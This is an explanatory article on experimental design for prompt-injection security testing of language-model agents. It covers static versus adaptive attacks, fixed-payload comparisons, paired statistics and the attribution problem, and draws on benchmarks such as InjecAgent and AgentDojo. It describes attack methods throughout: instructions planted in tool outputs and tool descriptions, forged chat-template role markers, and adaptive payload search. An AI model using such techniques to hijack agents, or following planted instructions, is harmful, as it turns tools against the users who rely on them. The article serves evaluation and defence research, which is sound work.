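# Static and adaptive attacks in security experiments: holding the payload fixed, and the problem of attribution when it varies

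## What are static and adaptive attacks, and what does a security experiment compare?

Researchers often measure an AI system's security by attacking it. They feed it hostile inputs, count how many achieve the attacker's goal, and compare that count with the count for another system, or for the same system with a defence added. In a static attack, someone writes the hostile text before the test and the experimenter uses it unchanged on every system. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or revises the text in response to the particular system or defence. This choice affects what the count means. The question currently gets the most attention in research on prompt injection, an attack on language-model agents.

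### Agents and planted instructions

A language model takes in text and produces text. A language-model agent connects a model to tools, which are functions that read a mailbox, search the web or transfer money. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on hardening agents against injection, describes the usual loop. The model starts with a system prompt from the developer and a task from the user. At each step it writes some text and may call tools. The results are added to everything it has already read, and the next step depends on all of it. The run ends when the model makes no further tool call.

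All of this reaches the model as text, and *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that language models have no formal way to tell instructions from data. A sentence on a web page that reads like an order can therefore work like one. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material that the agent's tools will fetch. In a direct prompt injection, hostile text in the user's own input overrides the developer's system prompt. A jailbreak also comes from the user, who wants the model to do something harmful that it would normally refuse. In all three attacks, the payload is the text that the attacker places where the target will read it.

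Jailbreaks and indirect injections need different scoring. Refusal is enough against a jailbreak. Halting would also stop an indirect injection, but it would leave an innocent user without an answer, so He and colleagues require the agent to ignore the planted instruction and finish the user's task using the genuine data around it.

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example. A user asks an agent whether a certain dentist has good reviews on a health platform, and the agent calls a tool to fetch them. The tool returns a review written by the attacker, which consists of an instruction to book an appointment. The attack succeeds if the agent's next action is to call the booking tool, and fails if the agent answers the question without booking anything. The tool call determines the outcome, so nobody has to judge tone or intent.

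### How a benchmark builds a test case

InjecAgent and AgentDojo are benchmarks, meaning shared collections of test cases. Each test case pairs a user's goal with an attacker's goal and leaves a place in the data for the payload.

For InjecAgent, Zhan and colleagues chose the 17 tools in a catalogue of 330 whose output includes material that an outsider could edit. With help from OpenAI's GPT-4, they wrote one user case for each tool, consisting of three parts: an instruction, the parameters of the tool call, and a template of the tool's reply with a placeholder in a field that an attacker could plausibly control. In the dentist example, that field is the body of the review, not the reviewer's name or the star rating. They also wrote 62 attacker cases, of which 30 harm the user directly (such as by unlocking a front door) and 32 steal data. They paired every user case with every attacker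 case, which gives 17 × 62 = 1,054 tests. Each test begins when the tool's reply comes back, on the assumption that the agent made the right call to get it. A direct-harm attack succeeds if the agent calls the harmful tool as its next action. A data-theft attack succeeds if the agent fetches the private data and then sends it out, with GPT-4 simulating the reply to the fetch.

AgentDojo runs the whole errand. It has four simulated environments (an office workspace, a Slack team, a travel agency and a bank), each with a stored state of emails, bookings or balances that the tools read and change. Each user task comes with a program that checks whether the agent solved it, and each injection task, the attacker's goal, comes with a program that checks whether the attacker got what they wanted, for example whether a particular email went out. Debenedetti and colleagues decided against a language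 model as judge, since a payload good enough to hijack the agent might hijack the judge as well. Each user task also lists the tool calls that solve it, so an attack can go into a document that the agent will actually open. Pairing happens within environments:

| Environment | User tasks | Injection tasks | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
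| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| All | 97 | 27 | 629 |

AgentDojo has since grown. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) reports 949 pairs in version 1.2.2, so a result on AgentDojo means little without the version number.

### The attack success rate

The standard outcome measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack goals that the check finds achieved:

ASR = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

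Here N is the number of test cases, and sᵢ is 1 if the attacker reached the goal in case i within the allowed number of attempts and 0 otherwise. Allowing more attempts can raise the success rate but never lower it, so careful papers report ASR@k, where k is the number of attempts allowed.

The ASR depends on which outputs N counts. Zhan and colleagues report one ASR over all outputs and another that excludes invalid ones, meaning those that broke the required format or merely repeated the user's tool call. The two can differ a good deal. If an agent produces 100 outputs, of which 40 are invalid and 15 carry out the attack, its ASR is 15% on all outputs and 25% on the valid ones.

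A low ASR can also mean that the agent is incompetent. In AgentDojo's 2024 results, Cohere's Command R+ had an ASR of just under 1%, but it completed only about 25% of the user tasks with no attacker present. OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 69% of them and had an ASR of 47.7%. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that weak models often fail at the attacker's task even when the injection has succeeded in getting them to attempt it. They therefore report two other figures with the ASR: the share of user tasks solved without an attack, and the share of attacked cases in which the agent still does the user's task properly. AgentDojo also lets experimenters check whether the agent can do the injection task at all, by giving it the task openly as if the user had asked for it, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes.

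Badly written attack goals cause the same problem. About 30% of the attacker instructions that GPT-4 drafted for InjecAgent lacked a detail the tool needed, such as the currency for a Bitcoin sale. An agent would have stopped to ask for the missing detail, and the test would have counted that as resistance. Zhan and colleagues rewrote those instructions by hand.

### Two senses of "adaptive"

"Static" causes little confusion. "Adaptive" causes plenty, because two research communities use it differently.

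One usage comes from work on adversarial examples, which are inputs (typically images) with small changes that make a classifier mislabel them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the adversary constructs after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of that defence and constrained only by the threat model (the stated assumptions about what an attacker knows and can do). If the defenders modify the defence, the attacker can take the new version into account. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, use the term the same way and found that others applied it too loosely. They broke all thirteen published defences they examined, almost all of which had come with an adaptive evaluation. A common fault was to reuse an attack that had been adaptive against an earlier defence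 without adapting it to the one under test.

In computer security, "adaptive" more often describes an attacker who tries something, watches what happens and revises. He and colleagues separate the two senses in a footnote to *PIPETTE*, calling an attacker who knows the defence "defense-adaptive" and one who revises while repeatedly interacting with the target "iterative-adaptive". In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the same four authors use "adaptive" on its own for an attacker who queries and revises, and "static" for one who writes the payload before the run and never queries the target. Someone who studies a defence's source code and writes a single tailored payload without testing it is therefore a static attacker by this definition but an adaptive one by the 2018 definition.

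An attack can use knowledge of the defence, feedback from earlier attempts, or both. One defence in AgentDojo repeats the user's instructions after every tool call, and Debenedetti and colleagues doubt that it would withstand a payload written with the repetition in mind. Writing that payload requires knowledge of the defence but no queries. Damianakis and Psounis don't tell their attack generator (the person, program or model that produces payloads) which defences are in place, but after each attempt it receives the outcome and a transcript, and it reworks the payloads that failed. The attacker in *PIPETTE*'s threat model has both knowledge of the defence and feedback.

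Some papers use "adaptive" more loosely. Debenedetti and colleagues run four prewritten attacks on each case, keep whichever works best, and call the combination adaptive, although only the selection depends on the target and the text of each attack stays fixed. A claim of robustness "to adaptive attacks" is therefore not very informative unless the paper also states what the attacker knew and how many attempts it could make.

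### What the experiment holds constant and what it varies

The independent variable is what an experimenter deliberately changes, and each of its settings is a condition. Debenedetti and colleagues ran GPT-4o with no defence and then with each of four defences, so the defence was the independent variable and there were five conditions. They used the same attack in all five. One defence, which has the model choose the tools it will need before it reads any untrusted data, lowered the ASR to 7.5%.

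To credit the defence with a drop like that, the experimenter has to rule out confounds, which are things other than the studied variable that differ between conditions and affect the outcome. The payload can easily be a confound. AgentDojo's strongest template addresses the model by name. When Debenedetti and colleagues tested it on GPT-4o, the ASR was 45.8% with a neutral form of address but 23.7% when the template called the model Claude. Comparing two models using text that names one of them may therefore produce a gap caused by the name. Filling in the right name for each model removes that problem but makes the payloads slightly different. "The same attack" can therefore mean the same characters or the same template, and a paper should state which.

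Identical payloads don't remove every confound. On InjecAgent's basic cases, a prompted GPT-4 agent had an ASR of 23.6%, compared with 6.6% for a version of GPT-4 fine-tuned (trained further) for tool use. But the prompted agent used ReAct, a format in which the model writes out its reasoning before each action, while the fine-tuned one used OpenAI's function-calling interface. Because both training and interface differed, we can't tell from this comparison how much each affected the ASR.

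Internal validity is the degree to which a design supports the claim that the independent variable caused the difference. External validity is the degree to which the result carries over to other tasks, models and attackers. A well-controlled experiment can have high internal validity but low external validity. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge two limits on the external validity of their test. Their payloads fill the whole field, whereas a real attacker could mix an instruction into a believable review. A harder version of the test also adds fixed wording, which developers can easily filter out, so it reflects only one point in time.

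The word "control" can mean a factor that the experimenter holds constant. For example, *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) describes a comparison of 13 models on AgentDojo's four suites that used the same scoring procedure and sampling temperature (the setting that governs randomness in a model's output) for every model. "Control" can also mean a baseline arm, a condition that the others are compared with, such as the run with no defence.

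A fixed payload can be held constant, as in AgentDojo's test of defences, or serve as a baseline for comparing attacks. Damianakis and Psounis use AgentDojo's own template as a baseline. They run it once per case, call the result the "zero-adaptivity floor", and compare it with the results of attackers that revise their payloads, so the attack is the independent variable. Against Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model, the template alone succeeded in 10.4% of cases. When their generator started from the same template and could rewrite it over up to 601 attempts, it succeeded in 68.2%. The difference measures the combined effect of revision and extra attempts. It doesn't show whether any defence works, because the target was the same model in both arms.

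Experiments with adaptive attacks use the same model to write the attacks against every target, but the payloads still vary with the target's responses. This variation creates the attribution problem, which is the difficulty of telling whether a difference in outcome came from the studied variable or from a change in the attack.

These designs address two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether a particular change altered the system's vulnerability. Answering it requires measuring the difference in ASR between at least two conditions. That difference is the fixed-payload effect if the payloads are identical, and the total effect if the attacker is free to respond to each condition. The second question is how vulnerable the system is to a determined attacker. Answering it requires only one system, whose level of ASR is measured under the strongest attack that the budget of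 attempts, computation and money allows.

Static figures can be a poor guide to that level. Damianakis and Psounis also attacked Claude Haiku 5.5, a commercial model from Anthropic, on a smaller sample of 97 cases. The template alone succeeded in 4.1% of cases, about six percentage points below its rate on Qwen3.6-35B. Allowing up to 601 attempts at rewriting the template raised the ASR on Haiku to only 6.2%, which left the two models 62 points apart.

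## What can be concluded when the payload is held fixed?

The simplest way to find out whether a change altered an agent's vulnerability is to write one payload per test case and reuse it, character for character, in every condition. Let y(i, c, p) be 1 if the attacker reaches the goal in case i under condition c with payload p, and 0 otherwise. Over N cases, the fixed-payload effect of going from condition A to condition B is

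(1/N) × Σᵢ [y(i, B, pᵢ) − y(i, A, pᵢ)]

Case i has the same payload pᵢ in both terms. If the user's task, the tools and the scoring program also stay the same, only the condition differs systematically, so the experimenter can attribute the difference to it. If the experimenter wrote a new payload for condition B, the difference could come from the payload, the condition or both.

### How much has to stay the same

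In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) applied this reasoning very strictly. A program called a tokenizer converts text into tokens, the numbered chunks that a language model reads. Chat models reserve certain tokens to mark where a system, user or tool message begins. An attacker can forge a message that seems to come from the developer by typing the characters of such a marker into a tool's output. The tokenizer on the server then either turns those characters into the reserved token or splits them into ordinary word pieces. The characters are the same either way, so an experimenter can change the encoding without changing the payload.

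Splitting the markers also adds 7 to 33 tokens, which might affect the model by itself. Zhan, Song and colleagues therefore included a control condition that kept the reserved tokens intact and split ordinary text elsewhere in the tool's output to match the token count. Compared with that control, splitting the markers lowered the ASR on InjecAgent by 39 to 66 percentage points on three of the four open-weight model families tested. The wording and length of the input were the same in both conditions, so neither can explain the drop.

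An earlier experiment that they cite lacked this control. It replaced the characters of the forged markers with look-alike Unicode characters, and the ASR on Qwen3 fell from 54.8% to 17.5%. That result suggests the same conclusion, but the replacement changed both the text and the tokens, so we can't tell which change mattered.

A fixed payload can also hide a real difference between conditions if it nearly always works or nearly always fails. An earlier study compared reserved and split markers on Qwen3-8B and found no effect, but in its sample the probability of the malicious tool call fell only from 100.00% to 99.99%. Zhan, Song and colleagues measured a gap of 8 points on the same model, and 50 points when they suppressed its reasoning step.

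### Paired outcomes

When every case runs under both conditions, each case has a pair of outcomes. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) notes that results from a benchmark of 164 programming problems aren't independent samples, because the same problems appear in every condition, so they need a test designed for pairs. The usual choice is McNemar's test, which uses only the cases where the two outcomes differ.

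Suppose an experimenter runs 100 cases without a defence (A) and again with it (B), using the same payloads:

| | Attack succeeds in B | Attack fails in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds in A | 16 | 14 | 30 |
| Attack fails in A | 4 | 66 | 70 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The ASR is 30% in A and 20% in B. In 82 cases the outcome was the same in both conditions, so those cases give no hint as to which condition is more vulnerable. That leaves 18. If the defence made no difference, each of the 18 would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a toss of a fair coin. The probability of getting 4 or fewer on one particular side is

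(1 + 18 + 153 + 816 + 3,060) / 2¹⁸ = 4,048 / 262,144 ≈ 0.015

Doubling this to allow for an imbalance in either direction gives a p-value of about 0.03.

Suppose the experimenter ignores the pairing and compares 30 successes out of 100 with 20 out of 100, as if they came from unrelated sets of cases. A chi-squared test gives a p-value of about 0.10, and Fisher's exact test gives about 0.14, so the difference from the paired result isn't due to the choice between exact and approximate methods.

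The reason is that some cases are easy for the attacker and others are hard, whatever the condition. If the outcomes in A and B were unrelated, we would expect only 6 cases to succeed in both (30% of 20%), with 24 succeeding only in A and 14 only in B. That would make 38 disagreements. A surplus of 10 is much less surprising in 38 coin tosses than in 18. The test for independent samples in effect assumes the 38, because it treats the variation between easy and hard cases as noise. Pairing removes that variation by comparing each case with itself. If b and c are the two counts of disagreements, the standard error of the paired difference is

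√(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N = √(18 − 1) / 100 ≈ 4.1 percentage points

For independent samples, the standard error would be about 6.1 points. An approximate 95% interval for the 10-point drop therefore runs from 2 to 18 points with pairing and from −2 to 22 without it.

Cases where the two conditions give different results are worth reading as well as counting. *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers* (2026), which compares chains of coding models with and without an attack, separately counts the problems that the attack broke and those that it accidentally fixed. In a test of a defence, the smaller count is of cases where the attack worked only with the defence on. Four such cases out of 100 might be chance, or they might point to a weakness that the defence introduced.

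*Form, Not Content?* (2026), a study of code repair, acknowledges that the exact test is conservative. The test also has little power when few cases disagree. If there are five disagreements and all go the same way, the p-value is still 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, which is above 0.05. A finding of "no significant difference" based on a handful of disagreements is therefore very weak evidence that a defence does nothing.

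Repeated runs of the same case shouldn't be counted as independent pairs. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026), an evaluation of a robot controller, ran three pairs for each starting scene and warns that McNemar's test treats them as independent, which can make its p-values too small. It relies instead on intervals calculated by resampling whole scenes, keeping each scene's repeats together. Someone who runs 20 injection cases five times each should likewise resample the 20 cases, not the 100 runs.

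### Repeating the test, and what it costs

A stored payload lets another group run the same attack, and the group can also check the statistics if the paper reports enough data. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026), which studies refusals by models that read images, reports both counts of disagreements for every comparison so that any reader can recompute the exact p-value, which depends only on those counts.

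Storing the payload isn't quite enough to reproduce a result. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* corrected three of AgentDojo's checks for the banking environment, which had missed attacks that reached their goal by an unexpected route. Someone who reran the same payloads with the original checks would count a different number of successful attacks. Model outputs also vary from run to run, even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable token. Zhan, Song and colleagues attribute this to the way servers batch requests, which changes the order of the arithmetic. They ran each configuration three to five times and accepted a gap only if an exact paired test found it significant in every run.

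Fixed payloads are also cheap to test, because each case needs one run per condition and no attack generator. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) ran 460 trials for $0.36 in about 25 minutes. By contrast, the adaptive attack on Qwen3.6-35B described earlier allowed up to 601 attempts on a single case.

### The same payload earlier or later in the task

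Rashidi used that small budget to ask whether it matters how early an agent meets the payload. He wrote 20 scenarios, each with a user's request, a sequence of three tools that would fulfil it, and a payload asking for a harmful action such as sending data to an outside address. He then placed each payload in the output of the first tool, the second, and so on up to a fifth. The attack counted as successful if the attacker's target (an email address, for example) appeared in the arguments of an action the agent took. These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini:

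| Depth of payload | Trials | Agent reached the payload | Attack succeeded | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 18 | 12 | 60% |
| 2 | 20 | 7 | 4 | 20% |
| 3 | 20 | 7 | 2 | 10% |
| 4 | 20 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 20 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The third column matters most for interpreting the fifth, because an agent decides which tools to call and often had its answer before it got to the tool with the payload. Scenarios require only three tools, so agents almost never reached a payload at depth 4 or 5. In five combinations of scenario and depth, a software bug kept the payload out of the tool's output, and the payload counts as never reached in those trials.

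Depth lowered the ASR from 60% to 20%, and because the payload was fixed, its wording can't explain the drop. Most of the drop came from the agent not reading the payload. Among the runs that reached it, the attack succeeded in 12 of 18 at depth 1 and 4 of 7 at depth 2, a difference that could easily be chance with so few runs. Even when an agent experiment uses identical payloads, the condition can still affect what the model reads. Logging whether the payload reached the model takes almost no effort and would make many results easier to interpret.

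The same issue affects Rashidi's comparison of models. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had an ASR of 0% at every depth. At depth 1, it called no tools in 9 of the 20 trials, so it never saw those payloads. It called tools in the other 11 and followed none of the injected instructions. Rashidi predicts that the ASR would climb towards GPT-4o-mini's 60% if a deployment forced Haiku to use its tools. That seems doubtful given those 11 trials, although they are too few to settle it.

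The sample is small throughout, and the 95% interval for the 60% figure runs from 39% to 78%. Rashidi tested the drop from depth 1 to depth 2 with Fisher's test, which treats the two sets of trials as unrelated, and got a p-value of 0.023. But the same 20 scenarios appear at both depths, so a paired test is the right one. In his scenario-level results, 10 scenarios succeeded only at depth 1 and 2 only at depth 2, and the exact paired test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.039. Pairing raised the p-value because success at one depth didn't predict success at the other. Two scenarios succeeded at both, about as many as expected by chance.

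### The same payload in a tool's output or its description

*The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, the comparison of 13 models mentioned earlier, is a much larger experiment of the same type. An agent's model reads a written description of each tool before deciding which tools to call, so someone who controls a tool can plant a payload in its description as well as in its output. The researchers gave each agent a tool under the attacker's control and put a byte-identical payload in either its description or its output, keeping the user task, attack goal, set of tools and success check the same.

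Attackers have developed separate techniques for outputs and for descriptions, and a test using the best of each would be closer to what a real attacker would do. The researchers decided against it because the payloads would then differ in content as well as location, which would confound the comparison.

Averaged over all the models, location hardly seems to matter. For individual models it matters enormously:

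| Model | ASR with payload in output | ASR with payload in description |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 29.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |
| Average of all 13 models | 37.5% | 31.5% |

A buyer who tested only outputs would conclude that Gemini-3-Flash is far safer than GPT-4.1, but testing only descriptions would reverse that conclusion. Moving the payload between outputs and descriptions changed which model ranked as safer in 35 of the 78 pairs (44.9%) formed by the thirteen models. The share ranged from 38.5% in the travel suite to 57.7% in the workspace suite.

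Some of those swaps probably involve models with nearly equal ASRs, which noise alone could reorder. The interaction test is better evidence because it checks whether the effect of location depends on the model. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to all 6,830 attack attempts, with terms for the model, the suite, the injection task and the location, then added 12 terms that let the effect of location vary by model. The added terms improved the fit by 1,036.4 on the scale they used. If location affected every model alike, the improvement would be around 12, and anything above about 21 would be significant at the 5% level. The test treats the attempts as independent although the same tasks recur, so the exact p-value (about 3 × 10⁻²¹⁴) deserves little weight, but no plausible correction would bring the improvement down to 21.

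The content of the attack mattered even more than its location, since the ASR varied more with the combination of model and injection task than with the combination of model and location. A model that ignored one attacker's goal in a given location could well pursue another goal in the same location. The researchers claim only that evaluators can't treat locations as interchangeable.

Even when the payload is fixed, the model may not see it in every run. A payload in a tool description is always in front of the model, but one in a tool output reaches it only if the agent calls the attacker's tool. The published ASRs don't separate fetching the payload from following it, as Rashidi's do, so GPT-5.4's 0% on outputs could mean that it ignored the payload or that it rarely fetched it. Comparisons between models are also less controlled than comparisons between locations. Eight of the models ran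 on 175 task pairs and the other five on 403, so part of the gap between two models may come from different cases.

The experiment also used essentially one payload, a template with a slot for the attacker's goal, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation. The template presents the goal as a step that must come before the tool is used. This makes more sense in a tool description than in a tool output, which arrives after the tool has run, so identical text can suit one condition better than another. The mismatch can't explain the result for GPT-4.1, which was far more vulnerable to the output, but it may have inflated the figures for Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4.

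The researchers also varied the template on a few models that were especially vulnerable to descriptions. The full version had an ASR of 42.2%. Removing any one of its supporting parts, such as the justification or the urgent tone, raised the ASR to between 46.7% and 58.3%, while the bare instruction alone had an ASR of 21.7%. So the effect doesn't depend on a particular phrase, but the template was some way short of the strongest attack available. The researchers say that showing the pattern holds more widely would take several independently written payloads, each tested in both descriptions and outputs. The pattern held only partly in a small replication outside AgentDojo. Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-4.1 were still more vulnerable in the same place as before, but Llama-3.3-70B, which had been more vulnerable to outputs (about 32% against 5%), became more vulnerable to descriptions (75% against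 25%).

They used the same payload to test defences on three models in the banking suite. Repeating the user's request after each tool call lowered the ASR from 18.1% to 10.4% when the payload was in the output, but the ASR rose from 51.1% to 54.6% when the payload was in the description. A filter that hides unneeded tools from the model brought both figures to zero, but the agents' success on ordinary tasks fell from 64.6% to 27.1%. An evaluator who tested only outputs would have concluded that repeating the request lowers the ASR, and would have missed that it did not do so when the payload was in the description.

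### Identical attacks in security operations centres

Researchers in conventional computer security use the same design. A security operations centre (SOC) is a team of analysts, with supporting software, who watch an organisation's network for attacks. Measuring how well a SOC works is hard because nobody knows how many real attacks it missed. *SAIBERSOC* (Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues, 2020) proposes injecting synthetic attacks into the traffic the SOC monitors and checking whether the analysts find them. The paper compares this to how physicists test the LIGO gravitational-wave detector with artificial signals.

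The experiment compared two versions of a university's security operations center (SOC). One used the default alert rules. The other switched off 2,753 of the 19,731 active rules, all of which flagged activity the university allowed, such as the use of chat software. Both versions received the same recorded background traffic and the same two attacks. One attack imitated the Mirai botnet and set off many alerts. The other exploited a flaw in the Exim mail server and set off exactly one high-priority alert. None of the disabled rules responded to either attack, so both versions produced identical alerts about the attacks, and only the number of other alerts differed.

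Rosso and colleagues randomly assigned 124 student analysts, working in 63 small groups, to the two versions. Nine of the 32 groups with the default rules found the Exim attack, compared with 17 of the 31 with the reduced rules. For Mirai, the figures were 10 and 12, which is no clear difference. Each group worked with only one version, so tests for independent samples are correct. The reported p-value for Exim is 0.03, which matches a one-sided Fisher test; a two-sided test on the same counts gives about 0.04.

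If Rosso and colleagues had tested only Mirai, they would have seen no clear benefit from removing the rules, while testing only Exim would have led them to report that the change roughly doubled the detection rate. Each result is accurate for its own attack but doesn't describe the SOC in general. Rosso and colleagues recommend using a portfolio of attacks and more experienced analysts before drawing broader conclusions.

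### An effect for these payloads

A fixed-payload experiment can show how many points the ASR changed as a result of going from A to B, on the cases and payloads tested. Extending that result to other payloads requires further evidence, such as similar results from several independently written sets. The source of the payloads also matters, because a set collected against one system may work unusually well on that system. The ASR in condition B is not an estimate of how often a determined attacker would succeed, since adaptive attacks often do far better than static ones.

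For example, splitting forged markers into ordinary word pieces removed a large part of the original attack, and that finding stands. But when Zhan, Song and colleagues let an attacker search for ordinary tokens that the model represents almost the same way as the reserved ones, the attacker found some on three of the four model families. On Llama-3.1, substituting the representation of the nearest ordinary token restored the attack. A developer who treated the lower ASR as the remaining risk would have underestimated that risk.

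Rashidi used his results to calculate how often an attacker with more freedom would have succeeded. An attacker who knew the best of four writing styles for each type of scenario would have succeeded in 15 of the 20 scenarios at depth 1, compared with 12 for the original payloads. Planting the original payload in every tool's output would also have reached 15, if each success at a single depth carried over. Rashidi treats 75% as the ceiling because he reports that five scenarios resisted every style at every depth. Two of those five involve deleting data, which leaves only two deletion scenarios that could succeed, but his table shows three deletion successes under one of the styles. An attacker free to choose both style and location would therefore have succeeded in at least 16 of the 20, or 80%, without revising any payload.

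Since 12 of the 18 successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini came at depth 1, Rashidi suggests that filtering only the first tool's output would catch 67% of them with much less filtering than checking every output. That figure depends on the attacker spreading payloads evenly over five depths, as the experiment did. An attacker who knew about the filter would use the second output instead. Rashidi recommends extending the filter for this reason in scenarios that involve reading files, where payloads in the second output succeeded in three cases out of four.

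## Why is it hard to say what caused a difference when the attack changes too?

Experiments that let the attacker respond to a defence are more realistic than those with fixed payloads, but both the defence and the attack text then differ between conditions. If the attack success rate falls by 10 points, the defence may have stopped 10 points' worth of attacks, or it may have stopped 40 points' worth and the attacker won back 30 by rewriting them.

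### Two routes from a defence to the outcome

As before, y(i, c, p) is the outcome of case i under condition c with payload p. Let c be 0 for an undefended agent and 1 for the same agent with a defence. In an adaptive experiment, the attack generator produces the payload:

p = g(i, c, b, s, f, r)

Here b is the attack budget (the attempts, queries, computation, money or time allowed), s is the generator's skill, f is the kind of feedback it gets after each attempt, and r is chance. Chance matters because a language model that writes payloads generates text partly at random.

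The condition c appears in both functions, so a defence can change the outcome directly, by changing how the agent treats a given text, and indirectly, by changing the text that the generator produces. The indirect effect doesn't require the attacker to know about the defence. Damianakis and Psounis use a generator that has no knowledge of the defence, but the defence still changes the transcripts that the generator learns from.

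If p₀ and p₁ are the payloads that the generator finds in case i against the undefended and the defended agent, an adaptive experiment measures the average over all cases of

y(i, 1, p₁) − y(i, 0, p₀)

Both the condition and the payload change between p₀ and p₁. If the attacker's budget, skill, feedback or luck also differed, then p₁ differs from p₀ partly for reasons unrelated to the defence. The attribution problem is that we can't tell from the average how much of the difference came from each source.

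### One fall, several explanations

Suppose a generator searches for payloads against the undefended agent and then, separately, against the defended one. The experimenter stores both sets and runs each on both agents. Two of the four ASRs (invented for this example) come from replayed attacks, meaning payloads found against one target and used unchanged on another:

| | ASR on undefended agent | ASR on defended agent |
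|---|---|---|
| Payloads found against the undefended agent | 60% | 20% |
| Payloads found against the defended agent | 55% | 50% |

Without the replays, the experimenter would see only a 10-point fall in ASR, from 60% to 50%. The defence lowers the ASR by 40 points when the first set of payloads is held fixed, and by 5 points when the second set is held fixed.

To divide the 10-point fall between the defence and the rewriting, the experimenter has to introduce them one at a time. Adding the defence first and then rewriting the payloads gives

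(20 − 60) + (50 − 20) = −40 + 30 = −10

Rewriting the payloads first and then adding the defence gives

(55 − 60) + (50 − 55) = −5 − 5 = −10

Rewriting raises the ASR by 30 points in the first calculation and lowers it by 5 in the second. The data give no reason to prefer either order, so we can't tell whether rewriting raised or lowered the ASR. Averaging the two calculations gives −22.5 for the defence and +12.5 for the rewriting. These also add up to −10, but neither is the result of a comparison that anyone could run.

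How the difference splits between the defence and the payload depends on which is changed first, because the effect of changing one depends on the other. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an extreme example from Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, in which a drug activates certain proteins and then attacks a disease together with them. The drug and the activated proteins have no effect without each other, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero even though the drug works.

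Interaction is almost unavoidable when the attacker is competent. For the two calculations to agree, rewriting would have to add 30 points on the undefended agent too, bringing the ASR there to 90%. That would mean the first search worked poorly, since it found payloads that succeed only 60% of the time when 90% was possible. If each search finds the best payloads for its own target, rewriting can't lower the ASR on the defended agent or raise it on the undefended one. The calculations then agree only if rewriting changes neither rate.

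VanderWeele (2013), in *A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect*, gives the interaction its own term. The example then has three parts: −40 for the defence acting on the old payloads, −5 for the new payloads acting on the undefended agent, and +35 that appears only when the new payloads are used against the defence. This shows where the +30 came from (−5 + 35), but it still takes the undefended agent as the starting point. Starting from the defended agent instead gives +5 for removing the defence, −30 for returning to the old payloads, and +35 for the interaction, a total rise of 10 points.

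An experimenter who skips the replays doesn't know the ASR of the old payloads on the defended agent. It could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the defence's effect on those payloads could be anything from a 60-point fall to a 40-point rise.

### When the search fails

Now suppose a software fault cuts off the generator's feedback whenever it attacks the defended agent. Without feedback, the generator can't improve its attack, so it returns the handwritten template it started from. That template succeeds 17% of the time on the undefended agent and 5% on the defended one. The experimenter sees the ASR fall from 60% to 5% and reports that the defence lowered it by 55 points.

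The defence is as good as it was before. A working search would have reached 50%, so 45 of the 55 points credited to the defence come from the fault. An excellent defence tested with a working search could have produced the same two ASRs.

Replaying the payloads found against the undefended agent would have exposed the problem. They succeed 20% of the time on the defended agent, so a search that ended at 5% missed better attacks that were already available. More generally, if each search does at least as well on its own target as the payloads replayed from the other search, the total effect must lie between the two fixed-payload effects, as −10 lies between −40 and −5 in the original example. Passing this check doesn't prove that the search worked, because a search that ended at 25% would pass and still miss half of the successful attacks.

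Searches sometimes do worse than simpler attacks. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates its own injections, reports lower ASRs than AgentDojo's static template for several combinations of defence and task suite. Most of these involve weak defences, which let the template's blunt commands through, while AutoDojo's subtler text works less well as a direct order. The paper recommends treating the higher of the two ASRs as a minimum, since a real attacker could use whichever payload worked better, and one with more resources might do better than both.

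Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, describe a search that failed more completely. They trained models to behave as if an injection weren't there, which lowered the attack success rate on AgentDojo's static attacks from 39.5% to 1.0% for Gemma-4-12B, an open-weight model from Google. They then tried PISmith, a program that uses a reward signal to optimise payloads against a particular model. For most combinations of model and defence, the reward never rose above zero, which gave PISmith no way to distinguish promising payloads from useless ones. Dhouib and colleagues limited their claims to static attacks and didn't report the PISmith runs as a robustness result, reasoning that a failed optimisation isn't evidence of robustness.

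This case is less clear-cut than a software fault. A model that resists nearly every payload gives the optimiser few successes to learn from, so the defence may have kept some of the rewards at zero. If so, the defence did hinder this optimiser, but it might not hinder an attacker who also learns from near misses.

### Mediators and confounds

It's tempting to call any change in the attack a confound. That lumps together changes that the defence caused and changes that it didn't.

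*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* defines a mediator as a variable on the causal path between an exposure and an outcome, meaning that the exposure affects the mediator, which then affects the outcome. If a defence blocks one style of payload and the generator switches to another, the new payload is a mediator. The switch is a consequence of adding the defence, so it belongs in the total effect. Removing it would measure the defence's effect without the attacker's response.

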